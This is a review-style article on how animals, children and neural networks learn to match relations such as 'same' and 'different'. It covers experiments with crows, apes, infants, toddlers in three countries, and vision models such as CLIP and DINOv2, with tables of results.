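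The best support for the claim that perceptual learning is enough would be a learner that matches relations without symbols and without rewards for doing so. The crows come close, but they did get some reward for relational matching, because on identity trials the card that earned a worm matched the sample in its relation as well as its appearance. They had also had a good deal of earlier practice at matching.

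Smirnova and colleagues think that this practice gave the crows a general concept of sameness. Practice at matching isn't always enough, since Oden and colleagues' young chimpanzees had also practised matching and still failed. But the chimpanzees had trained with only two kinds of object, whereas the crows had learned that they might have to match by colour, shape or number. That may have changed the crows' inductive bias. Other researchers have tested this idea on children.

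Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, are not convinced that the crows matched relations. The experimenter could not see the birds and judged their choices by sound, so a crow might have switched quickly from one cup to the other unnoticed. The crows might also have heard or smelled the worms, which could have helped them in training but can't explain the relational trials, because both cups held worms.

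Dymond and Stewart also report a more serious objection from Vonk. A crow might see each card as a single pattern and match one card showing a single colour to another. This is plausible because the crows had learned to match by number. But if a card has two items and only one colour, its items are the same colour, and it is hard to say how noticing one fact differs from noticing the other without further tests to distinguish them. Dymond and Stewart call for such tests. They think crows might pass, since other researchers have found evidence of relational matching even in imprinting, the process by which newly hatched birds become attached to what they see.

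Crows can also switch between choosing a matching image and choosing a different one. Nautilus' *Why Neuroscientists Need to Study the Crow* describes a 2013 experiment by Lena Veit and Andreas Nieder in which crows looked at an image and then received a cue. They had to pick the same image again after a blue circle or a gliding sound, and a different one after a red circle or a burst of noise. Neither rule was tied to a single sight or sound, although following them required only comparing single images.

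### Is there a sharp line between people and animals?

Penn and colleagues accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as how alike two things look, but argue that only people can reinterpret these relations in terms of abstract roles. In "John loves Mary", for example, John and Mary have different roles, so swapping them changes the meaning.

Early experiments seemed to show that Sarah, a chimpanzee, could complete analogies between geometric shapes, but later tests revealed that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling because each involved two features. She also seemed to understand that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener, but nobody has replicated this result.

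Experimenters taught baboons to sort pairs of objects by whether they looked the same, and also to separate food from other objects. The baboons then had to treat two foods as "same" and a food and a non-food as "different". On average, they needed 14,576 more trials to do this reliably with new pairs. Penn and colleagues conclude that no animal understands what "sameness" in one task has in common with "sameness" in another.

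The results from crows and parrots are a problem for that conclusion. The birds had learned sameness as a relation between two cards, and they seem to have immediately applied it to two items on a single card. This looks a lot like understanding what the two tasks have in common.

Penn and colleagues' 2008 reply to critics predates the bird studies but contains an answer to them. Gentner and a colleague had objected that entropy cannot explain success with pairs. Penn and colleagues pointed out that it can, at least in principle, because a pair has an entropy of 0 if its items match and 1 if they differ. An animal could measure the variety on the sample card and follow the rule "if it is low, choose the card with low variety".

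This explanation is possible, but it does not fit the crows very well, because they succeeded with pairs in their first session and had no training on large displays. It may not fit baboons either. In 2013 Flemming, Thompson and Fagot tested whether baboons solve such tasks by responding to variety or by sorting relations into categories, and concluded that they sort relations into categories, as humans do (*Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*).

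Penn and colleagues make a stronger argument in the rest of their reply. They say that even if an animal sorts pairs into "same" and "different", these relations are unusually simple. If A is the same as B, then B is the same as A, so the animal doesn't have to track which item has which role. Relational match-to-sample therefore can't show whether an animal can reason about roles, even if many more crows succeed at it.

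But if passing the task doesn't show that a crow can reason about roles, it doesn't show that a child can either, so the task can't be evidence for a gap between them. The case for a sharp difference between human and animal reasoning has to rest on other tests, and Penn and colleagues propose some that don't require language.

### Apes and three-year-olds on the same task

Position is a relation with unequal roles, since the top shelf can't trade places with the bottom one. Penn and colleagues describe experiments in which seven chimpanzees watched someone hide a miniature can of soda in a scale model and then looked for the real can in the full-sized space. Six did better than chance when each hiding place looked different, but only two did when the hiding places all looked alike and only position could help. Even those two might have learned which spot in the model went with which spot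 in the full-sized space, because the four locations never changed.

In *Great apes’ capacities to recognize relational similarity*, Haun and Call (2009) gave children and other great apes a spatial task. Four-year-olds, chimpanzees and bonobos succeeded, but gorillas and orangutans did not. But lines or tubes connected the matching locations, so expectations about how things fall may have helped the subjects.

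Christie, Gentner and colleagues (2016), in *Sensitivity to relational similarity and object similarity in apes and children*, compared apes with three-year-olds on a task without such connections. Each subject saw two identical three-shelf boxes and watched the experimenter hide a toy or some food on one shelf of the first. The second box held a matching prize. For half the subjects, it was always on the same shelf as the first prize. For the others, it was always one shelf lower, or on the top shelf if the first prize was at the bottom. Both rules are regular, so only a subject that lines up the two boxes should find the same-shelf rule easier.

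In the second phase, each shelf held a container of a different colour and shape. The container that looked like the one in the first box was always one shelf lower, or on the top shelf if there was no lower one. Matching by appearance now led to the right answer under the shifted rule but the wrong answer under the same-shelf rule. A subject guessing at random would be right 33% of the time.

| Group | Same shelf, identical containers | Shifted shelf, identical containers | Same shelf, distinctive containers | Shifted shelf, distinctive containers |
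|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 21% | 28% | 70% |
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | 45% | 24% | 31% | 33% |
| Orangutans | 39% | 33% | 41% | 26% |

When the containers were identical, children, chimpanzees and bonobos all did better under the same-shelf rule. The low scores under the shifted rule were probably due to subjects continuing to look on the same shelf, which produces worse-than-chance results under that rule. The orangutans showed no clear difference, but they had trouble remembering where the first prize was, so they may not have understood the task.

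The chimpanzees and bonobos had no symbol training, and Christie and colleagues conclude that relational reasoning can emerge without language. The effect was weaker than in children, and only six of these apes were tested under each rule. But the effect appeared within the first three trials, so slow learning of particular locations is an unlikely explanation.

The distinctive containers changed the children's behaviour far more than the apes'. Children abandoned the relation and followed the matching objects, so their scores under the two rules almost swapped. The apes mostly ignored the matching objects, though the chimpanzees and bonobos fell to chance under the same-shelf rule. Greater distraction by objects therefore doesn't explain why apes lag behind children. Christie and colleagues speculate that the children's interest in objects may help them in the long run, because noticing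 that two things look alike gives children a reason to compare them.

### Foraging and geometry

Felsche, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *How can I find what I want?*, designed a task closer to foraging than choosing between cards is. Children aged three to five, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys took items from a series of containers. In one version, each container held either only good items or only poor ones, while in the other, every container held a mixture. A subject that has learned that containers are uniform should give up sooner on a new one that starts with poor items. The children's behaviour showed that they had learned the general pattern, and the chimpanzees' behaviour showed this to a more limited extent. The capuchins' results were inconclusive.

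Geometry has also seemed to separate people from other animals. In 2021 Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues showed people and baboons groups of four-sided shapes in which one differed from the rest. People found the odd one more easily when the others were regular, such as squares, than when they were irregular. Baboons learned to find the odd picture in a group, but regularity did not help them with the shapes. The researchers proposed that people represent shapes in a kind of symbolic code, in which a square has a very short description.

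Crows complicate that proposal. In 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder reported that two carrion crows, like people, were better at finding the odd shape when the others were regular. The baboons' failure therefore doesn't show that people differ from all other animals in this respect. The crows may not have been using anything like a rule, though, because a visual system sensitive to right angles and symmetry could give them the same advantage.

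## How children come to match relations: experiments since 1999

Infants have no words for relations and, unlike the baboons and crows, haven't received rewards for thousands of correct choices. They therefore come closer to showing what perceptual learning can do alone. Infants can't choose between cards, so psychologists infer what infants have learned from where they look.

### What infants notice

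In *Rule learning by seven-month-old infants* (1999), the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues played babies three-syllable strings that all followed one pattern, either ABA, where the first and last syllables match (as in "la di la"), or ABB, where the last two match. The babies then heard both patterns made from new syllables, and they told the patterns apart. They could not have done this by remembering which syllables go together, because they had never heard the test syllables before. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can learn rules that work like algebra, with slots that any syllable can fill.

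Later experiments extended the result beyond speech. Walker and Gopnik (2017), in *More than meets the eye*, cite several in which infants generalised patterns of repeated sounds or pictures. In one, oddly, four-month-olds learned a repetition rule in music that seven-month-olds did not. So the ability seems real, but it doesn't appear with every kind of material or simply grow with age.

Most of these experiments measure looking time. An experimenter shows a baby examples of one relation until the baby gets bored and looks away sooner, which psychologists call habituation. The baby then sees examples made of new items, some with the old relation and some with a different one. If babies look longer at the different relation, they must have noticed that the relation changed, because the items are new in both cases.

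In 2015 Ferry, Hespos and Gentner used this method to find out how many examples infants need. At seven and nine months, babies who had seen one pair of objects did not distinguish new matching pairs from new unlike pairs, but babies who had seen four pairs did. Anderson and colleagues reported in 2018 that even three-month-olds can learn the relation. Shivaram, Shao and colleagues, in *When do Children Pass the Relational-Match-To-Sample Task?*, list this experiment among several in which children learned a relation better from a few objects than from many varied ones.

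These results are some of the best evidence that perceptual learning is enough. The infants learned the relation within minutes by looking at a few examples, without words or rewards, though they did not learn it from just one.

But longer looking doesn't necessarily show that an infant has registered a relation. Like the baboons that relied on variety, an infant might get used to plain displays and then look longer at a busier one because it is busier.

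Hochmann, Mody and Carey proposed in 2016 that infants who register the relation do so by remembering one particular matching pair, such as two identical cups, and checking whether a new pair aligns with it. Kroupin and Carey think this may also explain the results with syllables. The method would be enough to tell AA from AB, but it would be a clumsy way to match one pair to another, because the child would have to remember the cups as well as every shape on the cards.

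Infants also get a lot of help in these experiments. As Shivaram and colleagues point out, infants see one relation many times, with the items perfectly aligned, and are tested almost immediately. Nobody has shown that they retain the relation after the experiment ends.

### The box that plays music

Toddlers can act on what they have learned, which makes them easier to test. In 2014 Caren Walker and Alison Gopnik published a version of relational match-to-sample based on cause and effect. An experimenter puts two identical blocks on a box, and the box plays music. Two unlike blocks produce no music. The experimenter then repeats this with another identical pair and another unlike pair. Finally, the child sees two trays of new blocks, one with a matching pair and one with an unlike pair, and points to the tray that will make the box play. For other children, the unlike pairs produce the music.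 (The experimenter actually controls the music with a hidden button.)

Children aged 18 to 30 months usually choose correctly after seeing only two pairs make the box play. But a matching pair also has less variety than an unlike pair, so Walker and Gopnik tested whether variety could explain the result. Half of their 80 toddlers saw ordinary pairs, and the others saw the same pairs glued together into single blocks. Gluing preserved the colours, shapes and symmetry, but there were no longer two separate objects to match. With separate blocks, 73% of toddlers chose the matching pair, while with glued blocks only 40% chose the corresponding block, which is no better than guessing.

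This is good but not conclusive evidence against the simplest version of the variety explanation. A toddler who sees a single object may think about its shape or colour and ignore the variety that would have guided a choice between pairs. Penn's co-author Povinelli and three colleagues were still disputing the evidence in 2021. The glued blocks also tested only "same", and "different" is harder for some toddlers.

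Kroupin and Carey accept that toddlers have some abstract idea of sameness but deny that the causal task requires matching relations. For any one child, the same relation always makes the music, so the child can learn the rule "choose the two that match" and apply it once, without comparing one pair with another.

### When children pass the full test

In experiments by Hochmann and colleagues, children did not pass relational match-to-sample until about age five, even with feedback or practice. This is surprising, because babies can detect sameness and toddlers can use it to start a music box.

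Differences between the tasks could explain much of this. On the cards, the relevant relation changes from trial to trial, so a single rule such as "choose the two that match" is not enough. The child also has to interpret the question "which one of these two cards goes with this card?", in which "goes with" could mean several things. The demonstrations in the causal task give children a reason to ask what the successful pairs have in common, but the card task gives a four-year-old no such hint.

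Laboratories disagree about whether four-year-olds fail at matching relations. Kroupin and Carey gave 24 of them eight trials with no training or feedback, and the children chose the relational match 41% of the time. The score fell below 50% mainly because of one misleading set of cards. Shivaram and colleagues also gave no training or feedback, but their four-year-olds chose correctly about 68% of the time. A second group, who had 16 trials, reached 72%.

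The shapes are one likely reason for the disagreement. Shivaram and colleagues repeated familiar circles, squares and triangles in new colours, while Kroupin and Carey used new and often complicated shapes on every trial. Interesting shapes may distract children from the relation between them. Hochmann and colleagues also varied how the shapes were arranged, which makes cards harder to line up. But the arrangement can't explain the whole disagreement, because Kroupin and Carey's shapes were always side by side and the second group in the other laboratory passed with that arrangement too.

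The two laboratories also selected children differently. Shivaram and colleagues gave every child three easy trials, such as matching a blue fish to a red fish rather than a yellow cup, and excluded anyone who got one wrong. This removed 10 of 41 children in the second experiment. The trials were a sensible way to check that children understood the game, but excluding those who made a mistake probably raised the average score.

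The safest conclusion is that many four-year-olds can match relations under good conditions, but small changes to the cards can make them fail. Any explanation of how the ability develops has to account for both these failures and the success of infants.

### Innate concepts

Children may not learn the concept of sameness at all. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants are born with "core knowledge", a small set of systems for representing things such as objects, actions, number and space. If the concept of sameness were also innate, perceptual experience would only give infants occasions to use it.

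The success of three-month-olds fits this view, because they have had very little time to learn. The failure of older infants after a single example fits it less well, because a baby born with the concept "same" should be able to apply it to the first matching pair and notice when the next pair doesn't match. A defender could reply that the baby has the concept but needs several examples to see that it is the relevant one. But then the theory can explain both success and failure, which makes it hard to test.

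Spelke's theory doesn't need an innate concept of sameness that applies to everything. Each core system deals with its own subject, and she gives language a large role in combining their outputs. So infants could start with core knowledge of objects and still have to learn that two cups and two musical notes can be "the same" in a single sense. The infant experiments show that something in a baby's mind makes relations easy to learn, but not whether it is a concept or a way of learning.

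### Comparing examples

Gentner thinks that comparison is a way of learning. Suppose a child sees a card with two red squares and then one with two blue circles. Lining the cards up pairs the left square with the left circle and the right square with the right circle. The shapes and colours differ, but the relation is the same, because the two items on each card are alike. Comparing the cards makes this shared relation stand out, and the child may then remember it without the squares and circles.

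If children learn relations this way, extra examples should help, as they did for the infants who saw four pairs. Striking objects should interfere, because they lead the child to match objects instead of relations. Christie and Gentner (2014), in *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task*, note that they do, in both infants and older children. The differences between laboratories also fit this account, since plain shapes in a consistent arrangement are easier to line up.

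Starting with examples that are easy to compare should also help. In 1996 Laura Kotovsky and Gentner asked four-year-olds to match patterns by symmetry. The children could match a pattern symmetrical in size (small, large, small) to one symmetrical in shading only after they had succeeded in matching size patterns to other size patterns. In what Gentner calls progressive alignment, children first compare close matches and can then find the same relation where the resemblance is weaker.

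The three-year-olds Christie and Gentner tested seem to have learned from comparison even without training. One group of 16 averaged 56% on relational match-to-sample, which is close to guessing, but rose from 42% on the first three trials to 69% on the last three. Another group of 13 three-year-olds improved by a similar amount, but two-year-olds did not improve. Because the groups were so small, this evidence is suggestive at best.

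Comparison probably helps children match relations, but progressive alignment may only draw their attention to a relation they already have. Gentner and her colleagues have acknowledged this, and Kroupin and Carey find the same ambiguity in most training studies.

### Learning the words "same" and "different"

Premack had credited the chimpanzee Sarah's success to her symbols for "same" and "different". Christie and Gentner tried the same idea with children.

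In one experiment, researchers asked two- and three-year-olds to help a puppet learn the words "same" and "different". The children labelled cards that each showed two objects, and were corrected when they were wrong. This continued until they had labelled five cards in a row correctly or had seen 24 cards. They then did a relational match-to-sample task, during which the experimenter did not use either word.

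The three-year-olds needed 11 cards on average and then chose the matching pair 69% of the time, while three-year-olds without the word training had performed at chance. Four practice trials with corrections on the relational task itself had not helped. The two-year-olds remained at chance after the word training, but almost half of them had never mastered the labels.

However, the training may not have taught the successful children anything new. Six of the 13 three-year-olds labelled the first five cards correctly, so they probably knew the words already. The children who needed seven cards or fewer later scored 83% on the relational task, while those who needed more scored 57%. Practice with the words may just have reminded at least the quicker children of a relation they already knew.

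In another experiment, the child saw a matching pair and heard "This is a truffet!" The experimenter then asked which of the other two cards was also a truffet. Two-year-olds chose the matching pair 65% of the time, three-year-olds 71% and four-year-olds 79%. Christie and Gentner argue that the word led children to compare the cards, because young children expect things with the same name to be alike in some way. The word was invented, so it could not have revealed the relation by itself.

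All these experiments used matching pairs as samples, so a child could pass by deciding that "truffet" means two things that match. Kroupin and Carey argue that this turns the test into the easier task of telling matching pairs from unlike pairs, which even infants can do. The results still show that a word can get children to use a relation much earlier than they otherwise would, but not that two-year-olds can match one relation to another.

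Shivaram and colleagues repeated two trials after the full test and asked the children to explain their choices, to see whether the words they used were connected to their relational matching. In the second experiment, children who used "same" or "different" in both explanations had scored 98% on the full test, while those who used neither word had scored 58%. The gap in the first experiment was smaller, 79% against 64%, and could have been due to chance. In the published version, Shivaram and colleagues write that children who used such words "tended to perform better".

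They conclude that having the concepts is the key to success and that using the words is the best sign that a child has them. That is plausible, but a child who has noticed the relation will mention it when asked for a reason, so using the words may be as much a result of success as a cause. Some children also passed without using either word. And words don't seem to help at every age. In a 2022 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, labels made no difference to how well 12-month-olds learned "same" and "different".

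Infants can notice a relation without words, so words are not necessary for that. Words may still be important for keeping the relation in mind and for using it when nothing in the situation points to it, as the full test requires. An experimenter can test whether words matter for this unprompted use by leaving words for relations out of the training and changing only what children look for.

### Eight trials of matching by size

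Kroupin and Carey ran this kind of experiment in 2022. They took the idea from the experiments with crows and parrots, which had combined training on ordinary matching with rewarded trials on pairs. They gave children only the ordinary matching, to see whether that was enough.

Each of their three trained groups had 24 four-year-olds, who did eight training trials and then eight trials of relational match-to-sample. In the number group, the cards showed either one figure or three, and the correct card had the same number of figures as the sample. In the size group, each card showed one small or large figure, and the correct card's figure was about the same size as the sample's. In the identity group, the correct card showed the same figure as the sample. When children made a mistake in training, the experimenter explained the right answer, for example by saying that two cards go together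 "because this one is little and this one is little".

No training trial required a child to judge whether two figures on a card were the same, and nobody used the words "same" or "different". The children received no feedback during the relational test.

To pass, a child had to get at least seven of the eight relational trials right. A child who guesses has about a 3.5% chance (9 in 256) of doing that, so fewer than one child in a group of 24 should pass by luck. The untrained group in the table is the one that scored 41%.

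| Training | No mistakes in training | Relational matches afterwards | Children who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 41% | 1 of 24 |
| Number | 4 of 24 | 64% | 7 of 24 |
| Size | 4 of 24 | 66% | 5 of 24 |
| Identity | 21 of 24 | 54% | 2 of 24 |

The number and size groups did better than chance, and the identity group did not. Kroupin and Carey argue that the training cannot have given children a new capacity, because improving a child's working memory takes weeks or months and the training took minutes. They also think it very unlikely that the training created the concept of sameness, because ordinary matching doesn't require it. Children match what they see to what they remember whenever they recognise a cup, so if matching were enough to create the concept, they would have acquired it long before the experiment.

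The remaining explanation is that some of the children could already match relations but had been looking for something else. Kroupin and Carey's 2021 review explains how size training could change this. Four-year-olds expect shapes and colours to matter, so in the size game they may begin by matching two pointy figures and learn that this is wrong. When they then see the relational cards, they are less sure that shape and colour matter and more likely to try other features, including the relation. Identity training doesn't have this effect because matching by looks works every time, and most children never hear a correction.

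Adults are a useful check because they certainly understand "same". *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning*, by Kroupin and Carey, describes experiments in which adults saw AA and chose between BB, which shares the relation, and AC, which shares one of the shapes. They chose BB about half the time. Eight trials of number or size training made them choose it more often, while identity and colour training did not.

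If the same explanation is right, even a matching game with no consistent right answer should help, as long as it penalizes people for relying on shape and colour. Kroupin and Carey report that such a game did help adults. This strongly supports their explanation, because all people could learn from the game is that the obvious answers are wrong.

The cards can also reduce the temptation to match by looks. Kroupin found that four-year-olds passed without training when the shapes differed only in size. This fits the success that Shivaram and colleagues found with simple shapes, so their results don't really contradict Kroupin and Carey's theory, though they do contradict the 41% baseline. Kroupin and Carey report in *Why Would 'Same' Go With 'Same'?* that even three-year-olds succeed when given explicit instructions. But instructions can teach as well as redirect attention, so this is weaker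 evidence than the size training.

After number training, 17 of the 24 children still didn't pass, and as a group those 17 scored at chance. After size training, 19 didn't pass, though those 19 did slightly better than the 17. The children who didn't pass may have needed more of the same training, or they may have lacked the concept or the memory to use it. Kroupin and Carey say that different explanations can be right for different learners, and this may be true even within a single class of four-year-olds.

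The contrast with identity training is also less secure than the contrast with no training. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as seven passes against two about one time in seven. Adults showed the same pattern, which makes the contrast more believable, but a larger experiment with children would be better evidence.

The number and size games may have taught some children a useful procedure as well as weakening their interest in shape. The correction "this one is little and this one is little" shows a child how to describe each card with a word and then match the words, which is close to the strategy Premack thought chimpanzees needed. The identity group's corrections gave a different kind of explanation, and only three children in that group made a mistake and heard it. Adults succeeded after the game with no right answer, which suggests that the procedure isn't the whole explanation,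 but adults hardly need to learn it.

Another puzzle is why training on the relational task itself works so poorly. Eight trials with feedback did not help the four-year-olds in Hochmann and colleagues' experiment, though one would expect being wrong to shift a child's attention there too. Perhaps children who learn only that a card was wrong try another shape, whereas learning that size mattered leads them to give up on shapes altogether.

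If Kroupin and Carey are right, their experiment shows only that a learner can have an abstract concept and still fail a test of it for lack of the right expectation. It doesn't show whether perception was enough to produce the concept. American children learn the words "same" and "different" between the ages of three and four, so the children who passed had probably learned them. Their concept of sameness might have come from looking at things, from comparing them, or from those words.

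### Toddlers in the United States, China and South Korea

If children fail because of what they expect to matter, then children who grow up with different expectations should fail at different ages. The causal task with the music box gives some evidence that they do.

American toddlers do well on the task, but they do worse by about age three and recover later. In 2019 Alexandra Carstensen and colleagues reported that Chinese children do well throughout this period. To find out what three-year-olds expected, they used an ambiguous version of the task. Two pairs of unlike blocks made the box play music, and both pairs included the same block, such as a blue square. The child then chose between a pair of blue squares and an unlike pair without a blue square. Children should choose the squares if they think the blue square makes the music, and the other pair if they think the blocks have to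 differ. American children tended to choose the blue squares, and Chinese children tended to choose the unlike pair.

*Relational Reasoning Across Cultures* (Carstensen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added children from South Korea. At 18 to 30 months, 68% of the Korean toddlers chose correctly when matching pairs had made the music, but 50% did when mismatched pairs had. Chinese toddlers had also found "same" easier. These results are a problem for the idea that toddlers everywhere start out understanding both relations, though children may just need more time to learn about "different".

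On the ambiguous version, 53% of Korean three-year-olds followed the relation, so they had no clear preference. On the ordinary version, they chose correctly 58% of the time for "same" and 60% for "different", and neither score was clearly better than guessing. By four, Korean children scored 79% and 85%, and American children scored 77% and 80%.

Carstensen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that relational reasoning appears early in all three countries and that experience then shapes which explanation children try. On this account, the American three-year-olds can still reason about relations but have learned to favor explanations based on objects.

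Language is one possible source of the difference. Children learning English pick up many nouns quickly, and this may teach them to attend to what kind of thing an object is. Children learning Mandarin hear and learn more verbs, which describe how things interact. Korean is a useful test because parents use many verbs but children's early vocabularies contain mostly nouns. In another study of Korean three-year-olds, those with better grammar did better on the causal task and those with larger vocabularies did worse, which fits the idea that learning nouns interferes with reasoning about relations.

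But the three countries differ in more than language. East Asian adults tend to pay more attention to the background of a scene than Western adults do, and parents may pass this habit on. Chinese preschoolers have also done better than Canadian ones on tests of self-control, and self-control could help a child ignore a tempting object. Carstensen and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational and can't separate these causes. Kroupin and Carey's training experiments are stronger evidence that expectations matter, because the children were randomly assigned to different kinds of practice.

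The Korean results may also have a simpler explanation. A score of 53% could mean that the children had no preference, or that the ambiguous task confused them. They might also go through the same dip as American children at a slightly different age. And they may not have been guessing on the ordinary version, since 59 of the 100 three-year-olds chose correctly across both relations. If they had all been guessing, a score that high would occur less than one time in 20.

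Adults in all three countries split about evenly between the object and the relation on the ambiguous version, yet they have no trouble with the ordinary version. A learner therefore doesn't need to prefer relations to find one when no single object explains the music. If Korean three-year-olds really have no preference and still struggle, they must lack something adults have, such as the memory to keep several pairs in mind while they look for what connects them.

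## Neural networks trained only on images, 2018 to 2026

Researchers choose every image a neural network is trained on, and many vision networks receive no words. This gives them more control than they have in studies of children, since they can't know exactly what a three-year-old has seen or remove language from the child's upbringing. If a network trained only on images learned to match relations, that would be good evidence that perceptual learning can be enough, at least for a machine.

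Most of these networks receive something besides images. In a same-different task, each training image is labeled 1 for "same" or 0 for "different", and the software adjusts the network when its answer doesn't match the label. Unlike words, these labels are of no use to the network outside the task. They provide feedback, as food did for the baboons, so a network that needs thousands of them is no better an example of purely perceptual learning than the baboons were.

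### Why sameness was hard for convolutional networks

By 2018 convolutional networks could sort photographs into a thousand categories, including breeds of dog, about as accurately as people. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image to detect features such as edges, and later layers combine these into more complex features. This works well for identifying a dog's breed, but sameness is a relation between two things rather than a feature of either. According to Quanta Magazine, the machine-learning researcher Matthew Ricci considers whether two things are the same to be the simplest question about an image whose answer doesn't depend on particular features.

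Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine convolutional networks on each of 23 visual puzzles, with a million training images per puzzle. The networks learned many of the puzzles about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. They did worse on puzzles about sameness, and on the hardest of these no network did significantly better than chance, although people had worked out the rule from about six examples. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components* later confirmed that position is much easier than sameness for such networks.

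The puzzles also looked different from one another, so the researchers next used a single set of images for both kinds of question, usually with two small squares of random two-tone patterns in each image. Some networks had to report whether the squares were side by side or one above the other, and others whether the patterns were identical. The networks learned the first task almost immediately. Whether they learned the second depended on how much space there was to place the squares in. Once the image was more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the training runs never got above chance, even after 20 million images.

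Widening the squares from 3 pixels to 7 raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to more than 500 trillion, yet it made no noticeable difference. Widening the image from 30 pixels to 180 made the networks do worse, though it only raises the number of places where a 4-pixel square can sit from 729 to 31,329. A network that memorised patterns should have struggled with the wider squares and not with the wider images. Kim and colleagues propose that the networks learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract the contents of one place from the contents of another. Such a template makes a real comparison and works for any pattern, but only for one arrangement of the squares. On this account, the networks had to relearn sameness for each arrangement.

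In a separate experiment, a relation network, which compares every pair of locations in an image, failed on new items. The researchers combined two shapes and six colours to make twelve possible items, and left one, such as the cyan square, out of the training. The network still saw cyan circles and squares of other colours. Its accuracy rose to about 90% on the items it had trained on and stayed at chance on the missing one. Kim and colleagues contrast this with newborn ducklings, which in a 2016 experiment imprinted on sameness after a single example.

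The difficulty almost disappeared when Kim and colleagues separated the two squares in advance and sent each to its own copy of the network. This version learned to tell whether the squares were the same within 5 million images, regardless of image size. Comparing two objects was therefore easy once they had been separated. Kim and colleagues suggest that brains separate objects using attention, working memory and the grouping of features.

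Networks without feedback connections can learn some sameness puzzles, although *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that other researchers cited the 2018 results as proof that they can't. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes networks that passed 95% on four of the puzzles in 2019, after training on photographs and then on 400,000 puzzle images. Depth also helps. Deep convolutional networks called ResNets can exceed 99% on the simplest sameness puzzle, while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance (*A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reviews both results). But in these successes, the test shapes were new ones similar to those used in training. When Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers tested ResNets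 on quite different kinds of shape in 2022, accuracy dropped sharply.

### What earlier training on photographs changed

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues mainly used this harder kind of test. They used four kinds of image: black squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. Networks trained only on 6,400 labelled images of squiggles performed at chance on new squiggles.

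The researchers then took networks already trained on huge collections of pictures and fine-tuned them, or trained them a little further, on the new task. A vision transformer from CLIP, a system trained to match 400 million images to their captions, performed best. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and can compare any two of them starting in its first layer, whereas a convolutional network can combine distant parts of an image only in its later layers. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on objects that were not in the fine-tuning images, where guessing would score 50%.

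| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Textured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Textured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

What the network learned from squiggles carried over to all the other kinds of image, unlike what it learned from photographs. This is probably because squiggles differ only in outline. A network trained on coloured objects can succeed by comparing colours and textures, which doesn't help it compare two black squiggles. In a further test with pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in outline, the network classified 89% as "same" after fine-tuning on coloured shapes and 2% after fine-tuning on plain grey silhouettes.

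This result looks a lot like what Kroupin and Carey found with four-year-olds, who matched relations better after a game in which matching by shape and colour didn't work. In both cases, the training helped by making the obvious features useless. But the children needed eight trials, while the network went through its 6,400 images 70 times.

CLIP's transformers, fine-tuned on squiggles, also scored 80% to 90% on realistic pictures of solid objects on a table. Two copies of the same object differ in lighting and rotation in these pictures, so the network was not just checking whether pixels were identical. However, one of the five training runs on squiggles generalised much less well.

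CLIP is weak evidence for what a model can learn from perception alone, because the captions it was trained on may have included phrases like "two of" and "same". Tartaglini and colleagues found that before CLIP was trained on the task, a very simple classifier attached to its output could tell same from different with 80% to 100% accuracy. CLIP's output therefore already contained the information, which might have come from the captions.

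### Two stages of processing

A network can learn to compare relations without training on captions. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2, the second of which had been trained only on images, on a version of relational match-to-sample. Each image showed two pairs of objects, and the network had to report whether both pairs had the same relation. CLIP and DINOv2 each scored at least 97% on new images, while a transformer with no earlier training scored at chance.

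After training on images alone, DINOv2 could learn a relational task from labelled examples that were insufficient without that training. This is strong evidence that perceptual learning helps, but not that it is enough, because DINOv2 still needed the labelled examples.

Lepori and colleagues also examined how the networks did this. CLIP's early layers carry out what they call the perceptual stage, in which patches mostly exchange information with other patches of the same object. This produces separate codes for the object's colour and shape. A relational stage begins around the middle of the network, where information passes between objects, first within each pair and then between the pairs. This is close to Premack's idea of labelling each pair and then matching the labels.

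To check that the labels were real, the researchers searched the network's internal numbers for a pattern that stood for "same" and another for "different". When they added the "different" pattern to the numbers for a pair of identical objects, at the layer where comparison within pairs peaks, the network treated the pair as different. This worked for any pair of objects. The experiment doesn't show whether the "same" pattern stands for sameness or for low variety, because the two are equivalent when there are only two objects.

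The code is abstract only up to a point. The researchers replaced the colour or shape codes of both objects with invented ones and checked whether the network could still compare them. It usually could if the invented codes were sums of familiar ones, and sometimes if they were blends. With random numbers it failed completely. A rule of the kind Gary Marcus attributed to infants, with slots that anything can fill, should have handled all of these. (Nobody can put random codes into an infant's visual system, so it is hard to know whether infants would do better.)

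Lepori and colleagues then tried to train the two stages directly into an untrained transformer. One addition to the training pushed the network to keep colour and shape separate, and the other pushed it to compare patches within objects, then within pairs, then between pairs. Either addition was enough for the simple same-different task, but the relational task required both.

| Additions to training | Same-different | Relational match-to-sample |
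|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Separate colour and shape | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Ordered comparison | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | n/a | 94.1% |

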